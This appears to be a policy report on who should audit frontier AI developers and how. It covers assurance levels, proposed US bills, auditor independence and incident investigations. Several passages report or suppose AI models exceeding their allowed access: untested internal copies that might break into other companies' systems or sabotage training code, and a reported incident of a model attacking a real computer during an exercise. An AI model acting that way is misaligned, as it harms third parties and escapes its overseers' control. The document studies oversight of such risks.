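In March of the same year, the company finished a new model and set 2,000 copies to work on its research code. The copies could edit the code and use the internet. Nobody had tested the model, because the company did not plan to release it until September and the framework sets no limit on internal use. The company broke no promise, so the compliance auditor has no violation to report.

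An adequacy assessment should expose the problem. The copies might break into other companies' systems or damage the code used to train later models, and the company might not discover the danger for six months. The assessor would recommend testing the model before internal use and restricting its permissions until the results came in.

That recommendation needs a criterion from outside the framework. One source is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the unofficial copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign it commit to judging whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before deciding whether to proceed with its development, sale or use. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that companies should reassess risks at least every 12 months, or sooner if anyone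 doubts that the framework is adequate or that the company is following it.

The gap in this example is realistic. Bodkin and colleagues report that developers used Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not public. A rule that applies only on public release would take effect too late in both situations.

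### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same layer can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor can conclude | What may escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, with some non-public information | Tests found no evidence of a particular danger in that system | Abilities that are hard to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
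| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with deeper model access, internal records and interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed models and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size took place | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
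| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including inspections of hardware | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor. It also doesn't mean that the criteria were good, since an AAL-3 compliance audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer had followed a weak framework.

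In the example of the 2,000 copies, an AAL-1 auditor examining a released product would probably never learn of the internal model. An AAL-2 auditor might find it through interviews or computing records, but only if the company mentioned it or it fell within the sample. AAL-3 covers every company activity by default, so the auditor should see both the training run and the copies at work.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

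The levels are a useful shorthand, but each combines time, access and methods in a single label. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors can sometimes, but not always, make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. An audit report should therefore state the level and list what the auditor saw and did.

### Auditors inside the company

Internal auditors work outside the teams that build models, run safeguards or approve releases. Their head, the chief audit executive, works alongside senior managers but reports to the board of directors. The board approves the audit plan and receives the findings, which makes it harder for a research director to block an audit.

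Gomez and colleagues recommend planning these audits by risk, with most of the effort going to the risks that remain greatest after existing controls. Their sample plan allots 100 days to checking the company's tests for cyberattack abilities, 100 to its safety filters and 80 to its incident response.

Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. They work within the company's security arrangements, so they can study unreleased models, full reports of simulated attacks and records of near misses without sending any of it outside the company. They also stay after an audit ends, so they can check whether managers made the promised repairs. An internal auditor would have had a good chance of noticing the 2,000 untested copies.

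Outsiders often see much less. In 2025, the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Gomez and colleagues say that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits.

The obvious weakness of internal auditors is that the company pays them. If they come from its safety teams, they may also audit controls they helped design. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to reassure the public by itself. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs and can restrict the most sensitive material to staff. Staff and specialists then need to agree clearly on who is responsible for each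 finding, or each may expect the other to follow it up.

Internal auditors may also struggle to keep up with model releases. According to Gomez and colleagues, major releases come about 110 days apart, so a team that audits model testing once a year would see about three releases between audits. They suggest annual audits for slow-moving matters such as board oversight, automatic monitoring for systems that change quickly, and special reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

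### What twelve safety frameworks promise

Few developers mention internal audit in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, and each area counts for a quarter of the total.

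The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. Zero means the framework does not mention the subject, 50 percent means a moderate treatment with important gaps, and 100 percent means the highest possible standard. Firm commitments received higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

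Seven companies scored zero on internal audit: Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent, because it subjects its framework to independent internal audit, though it was unclear whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only procedures. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 percent, and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10 percent.

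Some companies committed to more outside auditing. G42 scored 90 percent on external audit for committing to annual checks, and Anthropic scored 75 percent for committing to roughly annual ones. Anthropic limited its checks to procedural compliance, so they might not expose a gap like the missing limit on internal use. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

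Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The gap between the median score and this best-case score was widest for governance, which includes audit. The researchers suggest that companies could borrow mature governance practices from other industries but mostly have not.

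These scores measure only what companies publish, so a company that scores zero may still have internal auditors. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA are large listed companies, and Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at such firms. A zero means that nothing in the framework indicates that any internal auditors examine catastrophic AI risks.

The study also checked whether commitments were present, not their quality, so a company could score well with a danger threshold that was set far too high. Anthropic's score is based on its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, and this is a reason for some caution about G42's high marks. They published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check it.

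### When one auditor may rely on another

No single organisation is likely to have the skills to audit every layer. Financial auditors face a similar problem with corporate groups, whose subsidiaries may have different auditors. ISA 600, the international standard on group audits, requires the firm that signs the group opinion to direct and review the other auditors' work and to take responsibility for the whole opinion. American standards also let the group auditor divide responsibility by stating that another firm audited a particular part.

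Brundage and colleagues favour making one lead auditor responsible for an AI audit's scope, evidence and conclusions. The lead auditor would hire specialists in fields such as biosecurity. If the developer had separately hired a security firm, the lead auditor would still need to see that firm's findings and look for anything neither of them had covered. The main danger is that a lead auditor might approve a subcontractor's work without properly checking it. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings may help, as it has in financial auditing.

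The American single-audit system is designed for organisations that several overseers want to check. Under the Single Audit Act of 1984, a state, city, university or charity that spends large sums of federal money generally has one audit covering all its grants. Federal agencies must rely on that audit as far as it meets their needs. An agency that needs more can order and pay for extra work, but the new auditors must build on the first audit. These rules do not cover for-profit companies, but lawmakers could apply the same principle to AI developers.

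Sharing one audit could save a lot of work. Suppose a state regulator, an insurer and a government customer each want a security audit that takes 100 working days. Three separate audits would take 300 days, and the developer's engineers would answer the same questions three times. If one auditor did the full audit and the other two each spent 15 days checking it, the total would be 130 days.

But a mistake by the first auditor could then spread to all three. Suppose the auditor tests the safeguards on a test copy of the product and reports that they block 99 percent of attacks. Engineers have switched off one of the filters on the live product because it was slow. The other auditors read the test records, find them complete and accept the figure. All three auditors then publish favourable opinions based on a test of the wrong system.

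A second auditor should therefore first confirm that the earlier evidence concerns the right model, settings and period. It should then use its own methods to repeat a few of the tests on which the conclusion most depends, and look for direct evidence wherever the first auditor accepted the company's word. An auditor who relied on METR's review of Anthropic, for instance, would also be relying on the answers Anthropic gave METR.

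The second auditor can usually accept records that are easy to verify and slow to change, such as organisation charts, equipment lists and the dates of committee approvals. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about governance stay valid longest and findings about models go out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks. After six months, the auditor can probably still use an account of who may approve a release, but probably not a jailbreak test. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change.

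A second auditor of an AI company would need to see the first auditor's working papers to judge the quality of the earlier work, as government auditors must, but a confidential contract may forbid this. Developers and auditors should therefore agree at the outset who may read the papers later. Even with full access, the second auditor would need to do more work to reach an AAL-2 conclusion from AAL-1 evidence. Its report should identify every part it accepted from someone else.

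## Who should audit: private verifiers, government examiners or the company's own auditors

Lawmakers, researchers and several AI companies agree that someone outside a frontier developer should check its work. They disagree about who should do the audit, who should choose and pay the auditor, and who should act on the findings. Four proposals have prominent supporters in the United States: government-licensed private verifiers, government examiners, auditors whom companies hire under a voluntary accord, and compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a financial stake in judging the risk.

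### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea behind independent verification organizations (IVOs), or licensed verifiers, and called it "regulatory markets". In such a market, the government chooses an outcome, such as a low enough risk of catastrophe, and licenses several private regulators. Developers must then buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

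The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes letting developers hire private verifiers but explains the arrangement's appeal well. Legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and rules fixed in advance go out of date. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. Fathom (2026) adds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice.

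Private verifiers compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer a quick and lenient verifier to a thorough one. To tell them apart, the licensing authority has to examine how verifiers work, for example by repeating some of their tests. It cannot rely on whether their clients cause catastrophes, because catastrophes may be rare even among a careless verifier's clients. If a careless verifier has three clients, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there is an 86 percent chance that none of them causes one in five years. Its record would then look as good as that of a careful verifier whose clients each have a 0.1 percent annual chance.

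A licensing authority also needs something to compare verifiers' methods with. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the third-party audits described in one federal blueprint rely on methods that do not yet exist. Government examiners also face this problem, but it is particularly awkward for a licensing authority, which has to declare a verifier's methods adequate before anyone has used them under the scheme.

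### The audit chain in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan for licensed verifiers is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It has not become law, and Trahan has since revised it, but the July text shows how the chain of audits would work.

The bill sorts companies into tiers by size. A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

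Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside compliance auditor each year to check whether it had followed the framework. The auditor would need relevant experience but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted records and could question staff, although the developer could require it to read sensitive documents on site and restrict note-taking.

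Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO for a continuing adequacy assessment. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, management and safeguards kept catastrophic risk acceptably low, including the risk from models that only the company's staff use. An IVO would therefore have grounds to object to the 2,000 untested copies in the earlier example, even though a compliance auditor would not.

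Under the test for acceptable risk, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model is allowed to be more dangerous. An IVO would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree, and a developer could look for one that put a high value on the benefits.

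A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary would have to find the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. IVOs would therefore have a good reason to report the weaknesses they find.

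Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a model's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak, and recommends restricting access to the model. The IVO sends the report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot keep it from the government. By 15 March the company must tell the IVO what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the company must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report. The IVO must produce at least one such report every six months, and the Under Secretary can order extra ones.

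If the company leaves access as it is, the government has few options. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for breaches such as denying the IVO access or failing to respond, but none for rejecting the recommendation. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Otherwise the government's main power is an emergency order, which requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding.

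The IVO could therefore refuse to approve a model as too dangerous even though it is not dangerous enough for the Secretary to stop. Fathom, which supports the bill, named this as its priority for improvement. It wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill is also weaker on pay for IVOs than for compliance auditors. It bans result-dependent fees for compliance auditors but leaves IVOs to conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary has yet to write. Because the developer chooses whom to hire in both cases, a ban on result-dependent fees does not remove the incentive to please the client. An IVO that gives an unwelcome opinion may be paid in full this year but lose next year's contract.

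The bill also makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, small specialist firms might refuse the work, since one large claim could ruin them. But the immunity covers ordinary carelessness, so a careless IVO would risk its licence and reputation and very little of its own money.

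GAO would report to Congress each year on the IVO market, including the number of licensed IVOs, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were of the industry. Supply matters because revoking a licence is a weak threat when verifiers are scarce. If five very large developers shared two IVOs, revoking one licence could leave several developers without a verifier. Scarcity could also delay the start of the scheme, because no developer has to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients.

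### Trahan's revision

Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill on 19 November 2026. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new auditing, transparency and incident-reporting duties on AI developers in relation to catastrophic risk. The new version would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A state could then require a stricter audit than the federal one, though a developer might have to undergo both.

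*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports two more changes. One would widen the rules on reporting incidents. The other would create new audits and disclosure duties covering recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to develop its own successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on. These changes would give auditors more to examine, but neither account mentions a change in who chooses or pays them.

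### Government examiners

The clearest alternative is the SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow.

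In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues for the bill on the grounds that no industry gets to police itself and AI should be no exception. Government examiners do not depend on the developer to renew a contract, and if they are stationed inside the company, they are more likely to hear about an undisclosed model than an auditor who visits once a year. Some tests also require secret information, such as details of how weapons work, that governments are reluctant to share with private firms. Representative Josh Gottheimer's proposal to involve the National Security Agency in reviews fits that argument.

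Government examiners also have weaknesses. An agency must recruit people whom developers can pay far more, and embedded staff run the same risk of capture as bank supervisors. Government auditing would add to the concentration of state power that worries Brundage and colleagues. A change of administration could change what the examiners look for. Examiners would also start late, since Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

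Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, private IVOs would assess models, but a company would need government approval before releasing an advanced one. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The table compares the three bills.

| Bill | Who audits or tests | Who licenses, and what | Who can block a model |
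|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A hired compliance auditor for large developers, plus an IVO for very large ones | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses IVOs; models need no licence | The Secretary of Commerce, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | IVOs, with added audits of recursive self-improvement | A new regulator in the Commerce Department oversees evaluations; no binding federal safety standards | The federal government |
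| MONITOR Act | IVOs | The government licenses each advanced model before release | The federal government, including by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | No separate licence for private verifiers; models must meet government standards | The Secretary of Commerce |

The bills differ most in what happens when nobody is sure that a model is safe. The MONITOR Act requires the company to wait for approval, while the July FRONTIER Act lets it go ahead unless the Secretary finds an imminent danger. An IVO with the same evidence could therefore delay a release under the MONITOR Act but only write a critical report under the FRONTIER Act.

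Other proposals would assign these powers differently. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, under which AI companies would need a federal charter and high-risk systems would have to pass safety tests at government facilities.

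Anthropic has backed two rather different versions of outside testing. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and let developers pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

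On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", independent safety testing, and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Government agencies or licensed private bodies could do the testing. Because these rules would cover Anthropic, Amodei's support is evidence that a leading developer thinks it could accept embedded evaluators, but weaker evidence that they would be strict enough.

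### Auditors hired under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence lets each company choose its own outside auditor. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

A voluntary scheme is much faster than any of the bills. Even if Congress had passed the July FRONTIER Act on the day it was introduced, large developers would have had a year to arrange their first compliance audit. A voluntary scheme can also let auditors try different methods before the law requires one. If the first audits are badly designed, the companies and the White House can change them without going back to Congress.

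But the accord has no penalties. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry. Amodei welcomed the accord, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says he argued that the public would be at risk if even one company backed away from its voluntary commitments.

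A tight deadline may also affect whom companies hire, since a developer with a few weeks to find an auditor is likely to turn to a firm it already works with. The auditor will also have little time to negotiate access. The accord could still produce good audits if companies published what the auditor could see, who could edit the report, and what would happen if the two sides disagreed. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how thorough an audit was.

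### State rules

Some states have gone further than Congress. Tam reports in *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules, that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, though a developer with a weak framework could still pass them.

The Institute for Law & AI's essay describes a multiyear pilot in Connecticut, in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would give a developer some help in court, but the developer could still lose a lawsuit. The pilot could show whether enough capable verifiers apply. It will show less about how strict they are unless the state also checks their work, because a verifier that certifies every client might be lenient or might have careful clients.

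California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state added two laws on auditors in 2026, both listed as recently signed in a November release from Governor Gavin Newsom's office (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

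The Institute for Law & AI's essay says that SB 813 failed, but it predates Governor Newsom's release, which is the better authority on which bills he signed. The essay describes a version that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. Newsom's release doesn't mention this protection. The difference matters because the protection could be worth billions of dollars to a company, which would make a lenient verifier much more attractive.

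The governor's release also proposes rules that would go further than either law. Hadfield was one of the experts who advised on them. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The private verifiers would work alongside the state, which could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

### Insurance

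The Institute for Law & AI wants compulsory liability insurance to replace the verifier that a developer chooses and pays. A verifier that approves a dangerous model might lose its licence, whereas an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay claims. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to inspect the developer properly and charge it more for poor safeguards. The developer would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that attracted customers by being lenient would bear some of the cost of any resulting harm.

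The share of the damage that an insurer pays depends on the policy's limit. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and its insurance covers the first $1 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million of it. The insurer has no financial reason to insist on a safety measure that costs $20 million a year, even if it would remove the risk entirely. Raising the limit would help, but few insurers could cover the worst cases, and a large enough catastrophe might bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer.

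Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are none for the catastrophes that most worry lawmakers. Insurance is better suited to smaller and more frequent harms, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, because claims would soon accumulate and insurers could learn which safeguards reduced them. For catastrophic risks, insurance could supplement an audit. An insurer might refuse to cover a developer that would not share its IVO's full report.

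### What happened when somebody else chose the auditor

The best evidence on auditor selection comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system for two years and kept the rest under the old one.

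In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke). Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent actually did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Many of the same auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better auditors does not fully explain the difference. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters.

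This is strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their auditors freely. It does not show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Particulates are also easier to check than a model's ability to deceive its testers, because an engineer can repeat a chimney measurement with the same instrument, whereas two AI evaluators may reasonably choose different tests.

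Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but there are only a handful of AI developers and few qualified auditors, so random assignment might give a developer an auditor who had recently worked for it or for a close competitor. A licensing authority could first exclude auditors with a conflict and then choose at random from the rest. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the authority would set the fee and the length of the appointment. A developer could ask for a replacement, but the authority would decide. This change would fit into the FRONTIER Act and keep private verifiers.

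### What delegation did at Boeing

The company's own auditors have the best access, but Boeing's experience suggests that regulators should limit the work they delegate to them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allows some manufacturers' employees to do certification work on its behalf while remaining on the company's payroll. The FAA relied on such employees for much of its work on Boeing's 737 MAX.

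Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure.

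Boeing's representatives worked for Boeing, whereas an IVO would be a separate organisation with its own licence, so the Boeing case does not settle whether IVOs would work. It more closely resembles an AI developer's internal audit team whose findings a regulator accepts as its own. Someone outside the company should make any finding that allows a dangerous model to go ahead.

The FAA's own conduct should also worry supporters of government examiners. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's urging. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the people manufacturers appoint to act on the agency's behalf. This makes the appointments more independent but does not protect government experts from managers who side with the company.

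### Inspectors who stay

Nuclear inspection is a closer model for the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. They can enter any part of the plant and talk to workers, and they normally stay no more than seven years, to reduce the risk that they become too close to the operator. Operators' fees cover most of the commission's costs, but operators cannot choose an inspector or withhold payment after a bad report. Inspectors can therefore be independent even when industry funds them, provided the company does not control their appointment.

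Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant while the damage developed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also let the operator postpone an inspection that would have found the damage sooner, and the commission's inspector general concluded that the decision was influenced by a wish to spare the operator expense.

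An AI developer would be harder to watch in this way than a nuclear plant, which stays in one place and changes slowly. A developer's staff can start a new training run or give a model new permissions in an afternoon, and much of the work happens on rented computers elsewhere. Embedded AI evaluators would need access to computing records and internal messages as well as to the developer's offices.

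### Dividing audits by what they require

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing systems in other high-risk industries to work out which AI audits public bodies should do. They give three main reasons for a public body to do an audit itself: severe risk, sensitive information, and the expense of verifying what the company says.

By these criteria, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the model evaluations that matter most for safety, especially those that require some or full access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could run tests that need no such access, as well as audits of management and security, which are well established in other industries. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public staff.

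This division puts scarce government experts where they are most useful. A private auditor can check whether a committee signed an approval without seeing classified information. Testing whether an unreleased model can help design a new pathogen may require classified information, deep access and careful handling of the results, so there is a strong case for having government examiners do it. Private firms can handle many routine security audits, but probably not an investigation of whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights.

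The criteria fit adequacy assessments less neatly. Deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable is a public choice, and an expert verifier has no special right to make it. Under the FRONTIER Act, private IVOs would weigh a model's benefits against the danger to everyone else. It would be better for the government to set the limit, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, and for verifiers to judge whether a company was within it. (Constitutional limits on what Congress may delegate to private bodies point in a similar direction.)

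Private verifiers and government examiners could then share the work at the same company. An assigned IVO would audit its management and ordinary safeguards, while government examiners would test its most dangerous models and repeat a sample of the IVO's work. The examiners would also need outside checks, because Davis-Besse shows that an agency employing public inspectors can be too accommodating to the company they inspect.

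Building a government team of that size would take years, and the accord's deadline is less than a month away. In the meantime, a developer could make its hired auditor more credible by giving up the power to dismiss that auditor. It could appoint the auditor for a fixed period, pay the fee in advance to a third party, and let a government centre such as CAISI choose which tests to repeat. These steps require no new law, and a company that refused to take them would at least have to explain why.

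## Investigations when several bodies can compel evidence

After an AI model causes harm, engineers want to know why it happened, prosecutors and regulators whether anyone broke the law, and lawmakers whether the law should change. These inquiries may all start at once and need the same logs and witnesses. Several of the bodies involved can force people to cooperate, and one body's use of that power can ruin another's case.

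### Why one inquiry serves three aims badly

Suppose an engineer switches off an alarm that keeps interrupting a test, and during the test a model breaks into another company's server. An investigator looking for the cause needs to hear that the alarm went off forty times a day, that everyone ignored it, and that a manager wanted faster results. That account would help the company prevent a repeat, but it would also help a prosecutor, so the engineer's lawyer will probably advise against talking to the investigator.

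The investigator could promise that nobody will use what the engineer says against them. People speak more freely with such a promise, but it may make a deserved prosecution impossible. Without it, the cause may remain unknown and other teams may keep ignoring similar alarms.

The inquiries also differ in what they must establish. Investigators looking for fault must show that a particular person or company breached a particular duty, and in a criminal trial prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators looking for causes can name several, including some that involved no rule-breaking, and can recommend fixes based on a probable explanation. Lawmakers care less about one engineer's conduct than about how often such incidents happen. They often hold public hearings, where witnesses can hear each other's testimony.

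When people refuse to answer questions, AI investigations suffer less than those in many other fields, because models leave detailed records and investigators can run them again. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a stranger's computer during a cybersecurity exercise that was accidentally connected to the internet. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Anthropic later questioned the model repeatedly about the computer. In 79 percent of its answers, the model described it as a target built for the exercise, and in the rest as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. These answers are new outputs rather than memories, so they are weak evidence of what happened in January. Investigators also still have to learn from people why staff approved the test environment, because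 a model cannot explain that.

### Four ways to compel evidence

A document subpoena orders someone to hand over records. It takes few resources to issue and can cover years of messages, but the company searches its own files and may miss or withhold something. American companies cannot refuse on the grounds that the records would incriminate them, but they can withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. This gives them a reason to have lawyers run internal reviews of serious incidents, though courts do not always protect those reviews. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered it to disclose a security firm's report that its lawyers had arranged, because the bank would have wanted a similar report anyway.

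A witness compelled to testify must answer questions under oath. The US Constitution lets individuals, but not companies, refuse to incriminate themselves. An investigator can sometimes overcome a refusal by obtaining an order of use immunity, which stops prosecutors from using the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness. Prosecutors can still charge the witness with lying.

In an inspection, officials examine the premises or systems directly. For an AI developer, this could mean running the model, reading its settings or watching live monitoring, so they depend less on what the company chooses to show them.

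A search warrant lets police or federal agents enter a property and take evidence without the owner's cooperation. In the United States, they must first persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. An unannounced search makes it harder for a suspect to destroy files, but a warrant is of little use when nobody suspects a crime.

### Who can use them in the United States

Congress has not given any federal agency a general power to investigate AI incidents, so investigators rely mainly on laws written for other purposes. The Justice Department can use grand jury subpoenas and search warrants if it suspects a federal crime. The crime might be unauthorised access to a computer, but a prosecutor would normally have to prove that a person intended the access, which is difficult if an AI agent broke in without being told to.

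Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted by SC Media, argues that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of such an attack files a criminal complaint. Some European countries impose such a duty, but American prosecutors can decline a case.

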